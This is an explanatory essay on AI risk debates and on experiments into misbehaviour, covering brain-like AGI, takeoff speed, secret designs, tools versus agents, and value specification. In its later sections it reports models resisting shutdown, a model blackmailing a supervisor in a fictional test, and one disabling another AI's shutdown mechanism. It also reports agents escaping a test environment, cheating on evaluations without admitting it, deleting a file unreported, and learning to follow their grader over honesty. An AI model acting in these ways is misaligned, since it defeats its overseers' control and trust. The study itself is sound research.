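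*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (Byrnes, 2026) argues that if people can bring about a good future, sufficiently human-like machines probably can too. But human social drives also produce spite and status-seeking, so an engineer can't assume that copying them all would make a machine safe. Loosemore did not address this problem in 2014 when he offered seven billion humans as working examples of his design.

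### What a mild language model shows

By 2025 many researchers had grown less worried because language models generally seemed helpful and decent. *How hard a problem is alignment*, for instance, describes its author becoming less worried over about five years, mainly because of the properties of these models. *Foom & Doom 2* accepts that the models' behaviour is some evidence about the models themselves, but argues that it is little evidence about a brain-like machine.

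The argument depends on where each system gets its abilities. A language model first learns to predict human text. When the next letter in its training text is "a", it learns to output "a" in that context, so an observation turns directly into behaviour. If the text contains kindness, the model will imitate it. People don't learn this way, because for a brain, hearing a word is different from moving the mouth to say it. A person who hears a strange remark may ask what it means instead of repeating it. Byrnes argues that people imitate others only when they want to, and that a brain-like machine would be no different. It could read any amount of kind writing and learn only how kind people behave, without imitating them.

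He estimates that 99 per cent of a language model's competent behaviour comes from imitation, and illustrates this with guessed figures for a difficult mathematical proof. The chance of a correct answer might be 1 in 10^50 before any training, 0.1 per cent after the model has learned to predict text, and 30 per cent after all later training, including reinforcement learning. On a logarithmic scale, imitation accounts for about 95 per cent of that gain. But much of the gain from imitation is learning to write sentences instead of random characters. For someone who wants a proof, the later rise from 0.1 to 30 per cent matters far more, and it comes from the kind of training that Byrnes considers dangerous.

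Byrnes is aware of this. He thinks reinforcement learning has already made newer models lie and cheat more, and that language models would become more dangerous if reinforcement learning came to determine most of their behaviour. In July 2026 he defended the 2025 claim in *LLMs are (still) mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* (Byrnes, 2026). One reader there was persuaded by the point that models learn something from every fragment of text they imitate, but need vastly more text to learn anything new through reinforcement learning. Three days later, Byrnes published a Q&A titled "RL & search is a terrifying way to build AGI".

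In a reply to *Foom & Doom 2*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research doubted that new AI systems would differ so sharply from language models. He said that developers would probably use language models as components of any new system. He also expected much of today's safety work to still apply, including methods for interpreting a network's internals and for restricting what an untrusted AI can do. He agreed that the two kinds of system could differ greatly in how hard they are to make safe. If he is right about the components, new systems might keep some of the mildness of language models, though training with rewards could still remove it.

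### How much warning there would be

The companion essay, *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025), argues that a brain-like machine could appear with almost no warning. Byrnes expects one within about 5 to 25 years. He thinks reaching superintelligence will take between zero and 30 person-years of research, and at most about two calendar years, once the approach does anything impressive. He also guesses that a single consumer graphics chip could train a system to human level. If so, tens of thousands of groups could build one, and governments would achieve little by watching large data centres.

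Byrnes argues from the human brain that intelligence has a fairly simple core, which language models lack. The brain's design fits in a small genome, and humans went from living on the African savannah to building rockets without any change to it. To the objection that somebody would have found such a core by now, he answered that a million-dollar prize hadn't produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis either. The comparison shows that a valuable idea can stay undiscovered for a long time. But Byrnes also predicted that language models would remain research tools, like programming software and Google, rather than become researchers. If that prediction is wrong, language models may find the next approach to AI themselves, in a world that has had more warning than he expects.

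Greenblatt wrote the longest reply to *Foom & Doom 1*. He argued that a worse version of any new approach will come first and need far more computing power. He therefore thought that somebody with a large data centre would probably use it to automate much of AI research more than a year before a gaming chip would be enough. Byrnes had compared brain-like AGI to DeepMind's AlphaZero, which taught itself Go and went from skilled to superhuman play with little extra work. Greenblatt estimated that this improvement takes 30 to 300 times as much computing power.

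Both could be right about Go and still disagree about what will happen. If the first human-level machine runs on one chip, a company can find 300 chips in an afternoon. If it already fills a data centre, and the company can triple its computing power every year, a thirtyfold increase takes about three years and a 300-fold increase about five. The dispute therefore depends largely on how efficient the first version is, which neither could show. Greenblatt gave about a 3 per cent chance that a small team with fewer than 32 top-end chips would go from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any larger group built powerful AI. This scenario is more extreme than Byrnes's, which allows up to two years.

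Another reader argued that evolution works by small changes that each have to be useful, so the brain probably contains many separate inventions, perhaps 20, and engineers who had found only a few of them would already have a weaker AI. A third reader replied that somebody copying a finished steam engine piece by piece may have nothing that works until the last piece is in place. Byrnes answered that a brain-like system won't count as impressive until it does something that language models can't. That is true, but it means the gap is short partly because he measures it from that point. As language models improve, a rival approach has to get further before it impresses anybody, so the gap shrinks even if the approach is no easier to develop.

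### Did the dangerous design meet the same standard?

Yudkowsky told Karnofsky in 2012 that nobody can judge whether a design is safe until it has a formal specification. By that standard, a neutral judge would have nothing to assess in Byrnes's case either. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes writes that nobody knows how the cortex works, and that he hopes nobody finds out until there is a much better plan for making brain-like AGI safe. He also says he won't argue there for his belief that language models will never reach superintelligence, and he only links to his reasons for expecting so little computing power to be enough. One reader complained that the controversial claims rested only on his intuition.

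A sketch of one design can be enough to refute a claim about all advanced AI, whether the claim is that it must be dangerous or that it will be as mild as a language model. Byrnes's sketch of a dangerous design is a fairly good counterexample to the second claim, because some people are both highly intelligent and indifferent to others, so the combination is possible. The sketch doesn't show that engineers will build such a machine, or that they will fail to give it a decent reward function.

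Byrnes had criticised LeCun for leaving the cost module's contents vague, but his own design in *Foom & Doom 2* has the same gap, which he describes as an empty space in the source code labelled "reward function". He treats the gap as a reason to expect disaster by default. That is sensible when deciding whether to build the machine now, since nobody should switch on a powerful system without knowing what its goals will be. As evidence about the chance of catastrophe, though, the gap shows only that the problem is unsolved today, and Byrnes himself thinks people could solve it. He is more hopeful than Yudkowsky partly because engineers will write the machine's innate drives directly, whereas evolution had to find humanity's by trial and error.

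Byrnes took up the burden of proof in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), where ASI means artificial superintelligence. The essay is a dialogue with an imagined optimist, who tells him that he can't declare a strange belief the default and make everybody else disprove it. Byrnes accepts this and argues for his belief. A machine that runs an innovative company for years is choosing actions that would almost never occur by chance, so something must explain how it finds them. In practice, he says, either the machine imitates people or it has goals and searches for actions that achieve them. He argues that imitation can't go far beyond what people already know, so a superintelligence must rely on search, and it would use any means available unless somebody prevented it.

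This is a better argument than an appeal to brains alone, because a critic can challenge it without knowing how the cortex works. In a comment on the essay, Victor Levoso questioned whether the two explanations exclude each other, since a machine could begin by imitating people, acquire roughly human aims, and then learn to search in ways shaped by those aims. Byrnes answered with a thought experiment about millions of language models sealed in a virtual world for thousands of years. He doubted that they would invent new sciences as humanity did unless somebody added a process for selecting which new ideas to keep, and he thought the selection would have to be based on the ideas' results. Over the centuries, he argued, that process would outweigh what the models had first learned from people.

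Levoso replied that a model might learn the process of invention itself by imitation. He suggested that competent adults who could remember only the last hour might still invent almost anything if they took obsessive notes, and that they would keep their social instincts. But he also thought that in practice developers would probably make such a model ruthless by accident. He therefore disagreed less with the forecast of ruthless AI than with the claim that ruthlessness is the only likely result of the method.

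Some readers changed their minds. One wrote under *Foom & Doom 1* that language models had given them a false sense of safety and that Byrnes was "just obviously correct". Greenblatt mostly kept his view during the exchange. Byrnes asked him what recent efficiency gains in language models consisted of, later investigated the question himself, and concluded that his own original view still held. According to *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff* (2026), the podcast Doom Debates interviewed Byrnes again that year after its host was surprised by how capable yet friendly Anthropic's coding agent had become.

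### Designs kept secret

Greenblatt had accepted that Byrnes might be unable to argue for his views because publishing the argument would be dangerous. *Foom & Doom 1* sets out the dilemma. If the details of how a brain-like system works become public, many groups will rush to build one, leaving no time for safety work. If the details stay secret, the public can't evaluate the risk and few researchers can help reduce it. Byrnes thinks secrecy could help one group that is far ahead to slow down and test its system, but he expects this to gain months at best.

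In November 2018, Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, announced that most of the institute's new results would stay internal unless it made a specific decision to release them. He worried that some results could speed up dangerous AI, and he wanted researchers to follow their ideas without first asking whether each was safe to share. Outsiders learned that MIRI was looking for new foundations for AI systems that people could understand, but they learned little about how. In December 2020, the institute reported that this work had largely failed and would no longer be its main effort.

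MIRI had not claimed to have a safe design, so others had no safety claim to check. Its silence mainly hurt donors, who had to judge two years of research by their trust in the researchers, and anyone who might have found the flaw sooner or learned from the failure.

The London company Conjecture published part of its plan in February 2023, when its leaders, Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, proposed "cognitive emulation", which would copy the logic of human reasoning but not the physical brain. They wanted to build a system from limited parts whose reasoning people could follow, so that its makers would know what it could and couldn't do. Their post described these properties but said little about how to build such a system. The company already had a policy of restricting ideas that might speed up AI.

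Even so, critics could see that Conjecture needed to show that understandable parts could do valuable work. Its parts resemble Drexler's bounded services, and Ngo had argued that parts a machine learns for itself will tend to outperform parts that people can understand. A system that reasons like a person might also deceive like one unless its makers leave that ability out, and the post did not explain how they would do so.

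Safe Superintelligence has disclosed less than either. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI, started the company with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy in June 2024. In their founding statement, they said they would advance capabilities as fast as possible while making sure safety stayed ahead, but they did not describe a method. By April 2025 investors reportedly valued the company at $32 billion. In a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Sutskever said AI systems generalise far worse than people do. He had ideas about why, but said they were among those that companies no longer discuss freely. He had also become more supportive of releasing powerful AI gradually, partly so that people could see what it was like.

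Sutskever thought it might be easier to build an AI that cares about all sentient life than one that cares only about people, because the AI would itself be sentient. He suggested that human empathy arises because people model others with the same brain circuits they use to model themselves. *Foom & Doom 2*, published five months earlier, rejects this explanation of empathy. Byrnes thinks empathy needs its own innate rewards, and that a mind without them can understand suffering and feel nothing about it. If Sutskever is wrong about this, an AI that relied on shared circuits for empathy could be callous however good the secret part of its design was.

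### What outsiders can still check

Critics can therefore test the public claims about a secret design even if they can't test the design. They can also ask questions that apply to any system able to do what its makers promise, such as how it finds actions that succeed (Byrnes's question), what makes it prefer one outcome to another, whether it keeps learning after testing, and who can switch it off. A company could answer most of these in a page without revealing its learning method. Refusing to answer wouldn't prove that the design is dangerous, but it would leave outsiders with no reason to believe that it is safe.

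Reassuring labels are poor evidence that a design is safe. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes complains that nearly everyone he can think of who is trying to replace language models with something more powerful uses words that suggest safety, such as "controllable" or "robust", to describe the work. He thinks most of these researchers are sincere but mistaken.

A track record helps more, provided it is relevant to safety. Sutskever helped make several of the main advances in deep learning, which is good evidence that his company can build capable systems. He also co-led an OpenAI team on controlling superintelligence, but OpenAI announced the team in July 2023 and disbanded it the following May, too soon to show whether its methods would work. An organisation with a secret method could build a better record by privately recording dated predictions about its experiments and publishing them later.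 If it published a cryptographic fingerprint of each document at the start, readers could check that the text had not changed.

Private review would let a few experts see the design, and could supply the neutral judge Yudkowsky wanted in 2012. Its value depends on how often the reviewers reject unsafe designs. Suppose only one in five such designs is safe, and reviewers approve 90 per cent of the safe ones. If they also approve 40 per cent of the unsafe ones, an approved design has only a 36 per cent chance of being safe. If they approve just 5 per cent of the unsafe ones, the chance is 82 per cent. Reviewers whom the company chooses and pays, and who can't publish a rejection, are more likely to approve unsafe designs at something like the higher rate.

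Byrnes's division of the brain also suggests that a company could first publish the steering part, which contains the rewards, and keep the learning part secret. Critics could then look for ways to earn the reward by doing harm, while rivals would learn little about how to make a machine more capable. Byrnes already works roughly like this, since he publishes ideas about social drives and hopes that nobody soon works out how the cortex works. But a reward that is safe with a weak learner may fail with a strong one, so critics could more easily use the published part to show that a design is unsafe than to show that it is safe. Someone outside the company would still have to see both parts working together before the company gave its machine much power.

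## Language models as a test of the older claims, 2020 to 2026

From 2020, outsiders could try language models that resembled the oracles and tools of the older debate, which gave critics more to examine than a company's secret design did. That year OpenAI released GPT-3, a large neural network trained to predict text.

A language model reads part of a document and gives every possible next word a probability. Its penalty in training is −log₂ p, where p is the probability it gave to the word that came next. The penalty is 1 bit when p is 1/2 and 3 bits when p is 1/8. People have already written the documents, so the model cannot lower its penalty by making the self-fulfilling forecasts that people feared from the Predict-O-Matic.

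Karnofsky's tool would compare many actions and report the best, whereas GPT-3 wrote a likely continuation of the text it was given. Given the start of a swindler's letter, it would continue the swindle. In 2022 the pseudonymous researcher Janus called this kind of network a "simulator". On this reading, the network is like the laws of physics and the characters in its text are like creatures living under those laws, so a character can scheme even though the network only predicts text.

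This explains how a system without goals can produce text that seems to have them, but it doesn't make the text safe. Somebody who follows the swindler's instructions loses the same money whether or not the system that wrote them has goals. A short program can also carry out whatever actions the text describes, as Tallinn had warned Karnofsky in 2011. Volunteers published such programs within weeks of GPT-4's release in March 2023. The programs prompted the model for a plan, executed each step and fed the result back to it.

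### Had the tool or the agent won?

Later that year, someone on the Effective Altruism Forum asked whether people could now score the predictions that Karnofsky, Yudkowsky and Gwern had made about tools and agents. One participant thought AI was plainly heading towards agents. They would consider themselves very wrong if, five years later, the leading systems were still basically autocomplete and couldn't take long series of actions without people, even though nobody had coordinated to prevent the development of agents.

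Another participant thought both camps had been fairly wrong. This person said that single systems were useful for many more things than the tool camp had expected, but were also "extremely non-agentic", which was surprising because such general ability had seemed to require agency. A third participant pointed to Sydney, an early persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which had tried to talk users out of shutting it down. The reply was that Sydney was agentic compared with a rock, but much less so than one would expect of an AI that could pass a law school entrance exam.

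Karnofsky had claimed that a general-purpose tool was possible, and that people should expect AGI to be one by default. GPT-4 was good evidence for the first claim, at least up to its level of ability. But by 2025 the leading companies were building and selling agents, as Gwern had predicted in 2016, which is good evidence against the second claim. The forum participant's test now looks easy to settle well before the five years are up.

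The Harvard computer scientist Boaz Barak thought the real disagreement was about where an agent gets its intelligence. In *GPT as an "Intelligence Forklift"* (2023), he compared intelligence to physical strength. A champion can carry a 300-kilogram load that Barak can't, but Barak with a forklift is stronger than the champion, because strength in this sense belongs to the driver and machine together. He argued that a text predictor could likewise supply intelligence to any agent, human or artificial, without being an agent itself, though it could play the role of one if asked.

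Barak accepted that people might build agents, but he expected the predictor to supply most of their capability, because nearly all the computing power spent on a model like GPT-3.5 went into learning to predict text. If many agents can use the same predictor, he reasoned, a world of competing agents is more likely than one with a single dominant AI. He added that such a world might not be safer.

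The share of computing power that a part of training uses is a poor guide to how much that part matters for safety. If a little extra training determines what the system does with its intelligence, a risk argument has to address that training. The share has also been changing, since companies have greatly increased their use of reinforcement learning.

### Skill and wanting

Nate Soares of MIRI thought the mildness of language models and their weakness at long projects were the same fact. In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things in the behaviorist sense* (2023), he defined wanting by behaviour alone, so that a system wants an outcome if it keeps finding ways back to it despite all sorts of obstacles. Nobody would say a blender wants to blend apples, but people might if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry and loaded itself with apples.

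Long tasks favour systems that can recover from setbacks. Suppose a task has 100 steps and a system gets each one right 99 per cent of the time. If any mistake makes the whole task fail, the system finishes 37 per cent of the time. If it notices and repairs nine mistakes out of ten, it finishes 90 per cent of the time. With 1,000 steps, it finishes about once in 23,000 attempts without repairs and 37 per cent of the time with them. A company that wants the longer task done therefore has to train the system to recover from setbacks.

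Soares also thought a system might pursue a different goal from the one its makers trained it on, just as humans evolved to reproduce and then invented contraception. He expected a system that is good at removing obstacles to treat a person trying to shut it down as another obstacle.

One commenter asked for a prediction that would distinguish this theory from others, and offered one in two parts. The commenter gave a 70 per cent chance that by December 2025 AI would write novels that readers liked at least as much as a random novel from an American bookshop, and an 85 per cent chance that, if so, a system as tool-like as GPT-4 could do it. The commenter didn't know how to define "tool-like" in a way that Soares would accept. Another participant thought that defining it was almost the whole disagreement, and would take several scientific advances. Without an agreed definition, the second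 part of the prediction couldn't be settled even if the first came true.

Other critics objected that Soares's definition covers too much. A language model can suggest a way around each obstacle when asked, and a program can carry out the suggestions. Together they want things under his definition, but their target is written in the prompt, where people can read and change it. A defender accepted this but said that the combination still counted as wanting, and that whether its wants would be transparent and controllable was a separate question.

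That separate argument matters more. If wanting just means reliably recovering from obstacles, then Soares's title is nearly true by definition, as he half admitted, and we can't infer from it whether the system will resist its operators. A program that retries a failed download also recovers from an obstacle. Steven Byrnes expects brain-like AI to be ruthless by default, but he voted against including the essay in a collection of the year's best posts. He pointed out that an AI could want both to finish its task and to act with integrity, and that the second desire could override the first when they conflict.

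### The burning building

A different dispute began when people observed that GPT-4 usually did what they meant. Matthew Barnett, who later co-founded the AI company Mechanize, argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) that MIRI's leaders should now consider alignment easier than they had believed. Many people had already made a cruder version of this argument and had received the reply Rob Bensinger gave in 2013, that knowing what people want is not the same as caring about it.

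Barnett accepted that distinction and denied that MIRI had ever expected AI to be ignorant of human values. His argument concerned what MIRI called value identification, the problem of producing a function that rates how good any outcome is. A machine might understand human values and still lie about them or stay silent. People could describe an outcome to GPT-4, ask whether it was good and usually get a sensible answer. He thought a successor could serve as a "human value function" about as good as an ordinary person's judgement. He agreed that it might still be hard to make a powerful machine care about the function.

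Soares replied that the dispute had never been about understanding. He cited the abstract of his paper on value learning, where he had warned that a machine could understand its designers' intentions and still not act on them. When Barnett repeated that he wasn't disputing this, Soares said he only partly understood the argument. He responded to the part he understood by saying that ethical dilemmas are the easy part. He thought the hard part was finding concepts that remain good targets when a superintelligence pursues them as far as it can, and that people's verdicts on ordinary dilemmas don't determine which concepts those are.

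The dispute centres on *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, a fable Yudkowsky published in 2007. It describes an Outcome Pump, a device that brings about any specified outcome that is physically possible. The owner's mother is trapped in a burning building. The pump doesn't understand English, so the owner gives it a photograph of her and sets it to increase her distance from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. When the owner rules out explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck. Yudkowsky concluded that there is "no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality".

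In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note to the essay, complaining that people were misrepresenting it as a claim that superintelligence would struggle to understand human values. He wrote that the essay was about how complex those values are, which matters for what goals a machine needs to have. He also said that its example wasn't about an AI. One reader replied that the essay's genie was easy to recognise as a metaphor for AI, and that Yudkowsky had used it that way in another essay of the same year.

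The older texts support what Yudkowsky and Soares say about understanding. The pump understands nothing, so we can't infer from its failures what an intelligent machine could learn. In the 2006 argument over smiling faces, Yudkowsky had already granted that a superintelligence could tell a face from a smiley. A MIRI research agenda that Barnett quotes also says that it is not enough for a system to be intelligent enough to work out its intended goals.

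But the same texts support Barnett's narrower claim. The agenda calls it implausible, if not impossible, to write out people's full intentions in a form a machine can read. Soares wrote in 2016 that extracting preferences safely from a model of a human would be "no easy task". In a 2017 talk, he described Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom, which floods a room because nobody told it when to stop filling a cauldron, and called the story a fairly realistic depiction of AI. These complaints are about what a goal leaves out, so a language model that fills in most of the omissions is progress on a problem MIRI had listed as hard, even though the agenda had also proposed that machines learn values from data.

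How much progress this represents depends on the system that uses the answers. Suppose the owner could have GPT-4 score a description of every possible future for the pump. GPT-4 would reject the explosion and the broken neck, so its scores would be a far better measure than distance. But the pump would select the future with the highest score, and some high scores would be mistakes. The mother might appear perfectly well in the description but actually be dead. Barnett thought it unreasonable to demand better than human judgement, since the essay refers only to capturing the judgements "you would make". He reads that line correctly, but the essay also warns that a more powerful genie finds paths its owner never imagined, and an ordinary person's judgement may be least reliable about those.

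Both sides conceded points about timing or scope. In 2010 someone wrote that controlling Earth's destiny was only modestly harder than understanding an English sentence, and Yudkowsky replied, "Well said." Bensinger later acknowledged that neither he nor Yudkowsky had expected machines to use language as well as GPT-3 or GPT-4 so early, and said this changed some of their models of AI. Barnett wrote in a separate post that an easily aligned GPT-4 "does not immediately imply" that AI more intelligent than people will be easy to align.

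When Barnett asked for a prediction, Soares said that models trained only on text from before 1990, if asked what superintelligent machines should do, would not invent the indirect methods that safety researchers later proposed. One such method is to have a machine work out what people would want if they knew more. Soares admitted that the prediction tested the relevant ability only tangentially. It would mostly show whether a model can do original philosophy, which many people with decent values can't do.

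### Agents told to switch off

Once companies were training language models to act, researchers could put them in something like the position of Omohundro's chess machine. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues did so with thirteen models, in a study that the philosopher Thorstad (2026) describes in detail in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. Each model worked through a list of mathematics problems, using a command to fetch the next one. Partway through, it was told that using the command again would run a script to shut it down. The researchers counted it as resisting shutdown if it answered further problems anyway.

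The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown between 88 and 95 per cent of the time. An instruction to comply with shutdown cut this to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4 resisted 67 per cent of the time when told that the instruction applied even if complying interrupted the task, and 2 per cent of the time when told that shutdown took priority over "literally any other instruction".

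Thorstad considers this weak support for the claim that AI would resist shutdown during a catastrophe. The result came from a single task that involved no serious harm, and one model accounted for most of the resistance. Researchers at Google DeepMind removed all resistance in three models by telling them that complying meant going on to the next problem. The resistance also disappeared when they told the models they were being shut down because a more capable system would replace them. The team concluded in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) that ambiguous instructions had caused the original result, but allowed that resistance could return if the setting changed.

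The DeepMind result is good evidence against a survival instinct, because a machine that wanted to survive should have resisted more when it learned that it was about to be replaced. It's weaker evidence against instrumental convergence, which doesn't assume such an instinct. A model that avoids shutdown because it has problems left to solve is behaving much as the theory predicts. In these tests a clear instruction was usually enough to counteract the drive, and Omohundro had allowed for such exceptions. How reassuring this is depends on whether people will always include the instruction.

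In a test by Anthropic, its model Claude 4 read fictional emails and then blackmailed a supervisor who planned to shut it down. According to Fortune (2026), a Google DeepMind team found that scheming and sabotage for self-preservation fell to almost nothing when prompts didn't stress the importance of the goal, and that business customers almost never use such language. A team from Berkeley and Santa Cruz didn't use it either, but in one case Gemini 3 Flash still disabled the shutdown mechanism of another AI with which it had a good history.

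Evidence from ordinary use is scarcer. A second report by Fortune (2026) describes a study in which the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, examined 180,000 transcripts from October 2025 to March 2026. It found 698 cases, or about 1 in 260, in which an AI acted against its user's intentions or behaved deceptively or covertly. This rate is low enough to explain why most users never notice, but it matters for an agent that does hundreds of jobs a day.

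### How training changes what a model follows

The shutdown tests compared finished models, while *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) followed one model through its training. The researchers, most of them at OpenAI or the safety laboratory Apollo Research, used saved copies of o3 from several stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They wanted to know whether the model was learning to do what its developers intended or to score well with the grader, the automatic process that rates its work. The model's behavior looks the same in both cases as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

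To separate them, the team changed what the model believed by further training two copies of the same version on different sets of invented documents. One set implied that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty, and the other implied the reverse. Writing this in the prompt might not have worked, because a capable model may recognise a test and choose whatever it thinks the testers want. The team then gave both copies a coding task they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

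| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader rewards completion | Broke it when the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late version | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

By the later stage of training, whether the model kept its word depended largely on what it believed about the grader. Its tendency to side with the grader over users or developers also rose during training on 14 coding tests, though by different amounts. In a separate experiment, Højmark and colleagues used a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat in training. Its average shift towards the grader's preference was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

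This is some of the best evidence on whether a predictor stays tool-like, because the network stays the same and only the training changes. It supports Karnofsky's later worry about reinforcement learning, which Bengio also blames for much of the danger. It doesn't show what the released version of o3 would do, because that version also had safety training. The late version learned to pursue what reinforcement learning directly measures, a foreseeable goal that some critics had predicted.

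### Cheating from 0.8 to 62.8 per cent

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Less dramatic cheating is common. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026) that every model it had checked tried to cheat on tests of hacking skill, which limit what a model may attack. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives cheating rates over 475 runs per model, including 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4 and 9.1 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7. When AISI later asked models about their cheating, they described it as wrong less than half the time.

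AISI found no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more or less, and inferred that the details of training, including alignment training, matter a great deal. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published a wider comparison of 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Each agent faced 25 scenarios, with five attempts at every variant (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Cheating included tampering with the scoring and crossing boundaries that the agent should have respected. One agent, asked to free up space in a shared store, deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and didn't report the deletion.

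OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8 per cent of runs. The Ukrainian site InternetUA (2026) lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 at 4.1 per cent, Grok 4.7 at 50.9 per cent and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash at 62.8 per cent. It also reports that several models whose weights anyone can download were among the worst.

These rates suggest that much of the difference comes from training rather than from the models' basic parts. All the leading models are large neural networks trained first to predict text and then with reinforcement learning, yet the worst cheated 78 times as often as the best. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 per cent of runs, about an eighth of the rate for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Companies publish too little about their models to rule out differences in size or internal structure, but such a large gap between two models from one company makes it hard to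 believe that cheating is a fixed property of all such models.

The comparison can't show that the parts are unimportant, because every system in it is an agent built in roughly the same way. Testing that would require running similar tasks on a system that only proposes actions, and counting how many of its proposals would have broken the rules. Even at the best result, 0.8 per cent, an agent that completed 500 tasks a day would cheat on about four of them, if the rate in ordinary work matched the test.

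Højmark and colleagues show examples of models recognising a test of reward-seeking and choosing the answer they expected the testers to prefer. A model that follows its grader could score very well on any test it recognises, so their method of changing a model's beliefs would be a useful check on the models with the lowest cheating rates. If a model still didn't cheat when it believed the grader wanted it to, its low cheating rate would be much stronger evidence that it wasn't just following its grader.

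### Two readings of the record

Yudkowsky and Soares answer the older objection in *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page in the online supplement to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that engineers grow AIs instead of crafting them, and so can't make them docile tools just by wanting to. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated on programming tasks and, according to users, sometimes hid it, though neither its makers nor its users wanted this. OpenAI's o1 had left its test environment to repair a broken test. Companies were also trying to make their models more agentic because customers and investors wanted agents. Yudkowsky and Soares expected AIs to become more driven as training made them more effective.

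Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), all at Mechanize, answered the book that November in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They object that the book replaces evidence with parables. Yudkowsky and Soares had listed six kinds of bad behaviour by AIs, including blackmail, cheating and flattery, and said that these fitted their theory that AIs have alien drives. Barnett and colleagues reply that every behaviour on the list is recognisably human, and also rare. They also argue that an AI that behaves well might be hiding its motives, but so might a colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office, and nobody suspects poison without a specific reason.

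They also reject the book's comparison with evolution. Natural selection can shape a brain only through the genome, which holds none of what a person learns, while training adjusts every connection in a network directly. They therefore expect the results of training to match engineers' aims much more closely. They also doubt that humanity will have only one chance to make a powerful AI safe, because many intermediate systems lie between a harmless machine and one that could conquer the world. Such a system could be hard to shut down but unable to take over the planet, as Microsoft is. OpenAI made its models more controllable from GPT-1 to GPT-5 by releasing them and fixing what went wrong.

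The charge of unfalsifiability is partly fair. If a chatbot's friendly behaviour is just a result of its training, but its unfriendly behaviour reveals its true drives, then no conversation can count against the theory. But the rival theory of human drives has the same weakness. People have lied, cheated, murdered and been kind, so almost anything an AI does will resemble something a person has done. Several readers of a copy on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that logical arguments can be good evidence about machines that don't exist yet. One thought the word "alien" was a distraction, because a superintelligent human with selfish preferences would be dangerous enough.

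Some claims on each side can be tested, and the results don't strongly support either side. If effectiveness alone made AIs more driven and less obedient, the most capable models should cheat most, but AISI found no such pattern, and Gray Swan's lowest rate belongs to one of the strongest models available. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that better training has taught these models when to behave, but they would then need to say what result would count against their view. The o3 experiment poses a problem for the opposing view that people get what they train for. The developers wanted honesty and useful work, but the training produced a model that would give up honesty when it predicted the grader would prefer useful work.

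Barnett and colleagues are right that companies have repaired many faults by learning from mistakes, and the gap between Google's two models may be an example. But companies also have to notice their mistakes, and AISI's finding that models often don't admit to cheating suggests that this will become harder as the work gets more difficult to check. Barnett and colleagues regard cheating and flattery as the most plausible kinds of future risk, because they already happen. The two sides therefore disagree less about what today's models do than the words "doom" and "theology" suggest, though they still disagree a great deal about what to infer from it.

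### What the experts had heard of

The same division appears among people who work on AI. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 researchers and engineers, whose answers fell into two clusters. People in the first saw AI as a controllable tool, and tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that operators could always turn them off, and that others overstated the risks. People in the second saw AI as an uncontrollable agent that would develop drives for self-preservation. Overall, 37 per cent of respondents agreed that future AIs would be tools without their own goals, and 51 per cent agreed that self-preservation and control drives would emerge in advanced AIs.

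The least worried respondents were also the least familiar with terms from AI safety. Field says in the abstract that only 21 per cent had heard of instrumental convergence. In a table in the paper, 63 per cent had never heard of it or had only heard of it, which would leave 37 per cent who knew at least a little about it. The two figures conflict, but by either one, most of these experts had not engaged with instrumental convergence, the argument that many proposed designs were meant to escape.

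Field suggests that safety advocates should start by explaining their concepts. This might help, but the survey can't show that learning the concepts makes people worry, since people who already worry have more reason to learn them. Only a tenth of the 1,090 people Field contacted replied, and most of the safety researchers came from one fellowship programme. The wording may also have made the division look sharper than it was. Respondents had to say whether future AIs "will be tools without their own goals or drives", and could not answer that it depends on the training, as the experiments on o3 later suggested.

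## Scientist AI: a predictor without goals, 2025 and 2026

If training largely determines which goals a system pursues, as the experiments on o3 suggest, it may be possible to train a system that pursues none. Yoshua Bengio and twelve colleagues proposed such a system, called Scientist AI, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* in February 2025. It would form hypotheses about the world and estimate how likely a given statement is to be true.

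Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues explain the idea in non-technical terms in *The Scientist AI*. They think a system's agency depends on its intelligence, its goals and its means of affecting the world, each of which comes in degrees. They want to build a system with a lot of intelligence and little of the other two. Bengio hopes to train a system that never acquires goals, whereas earlier oracle designs mostly tried to control a machine that already had them.

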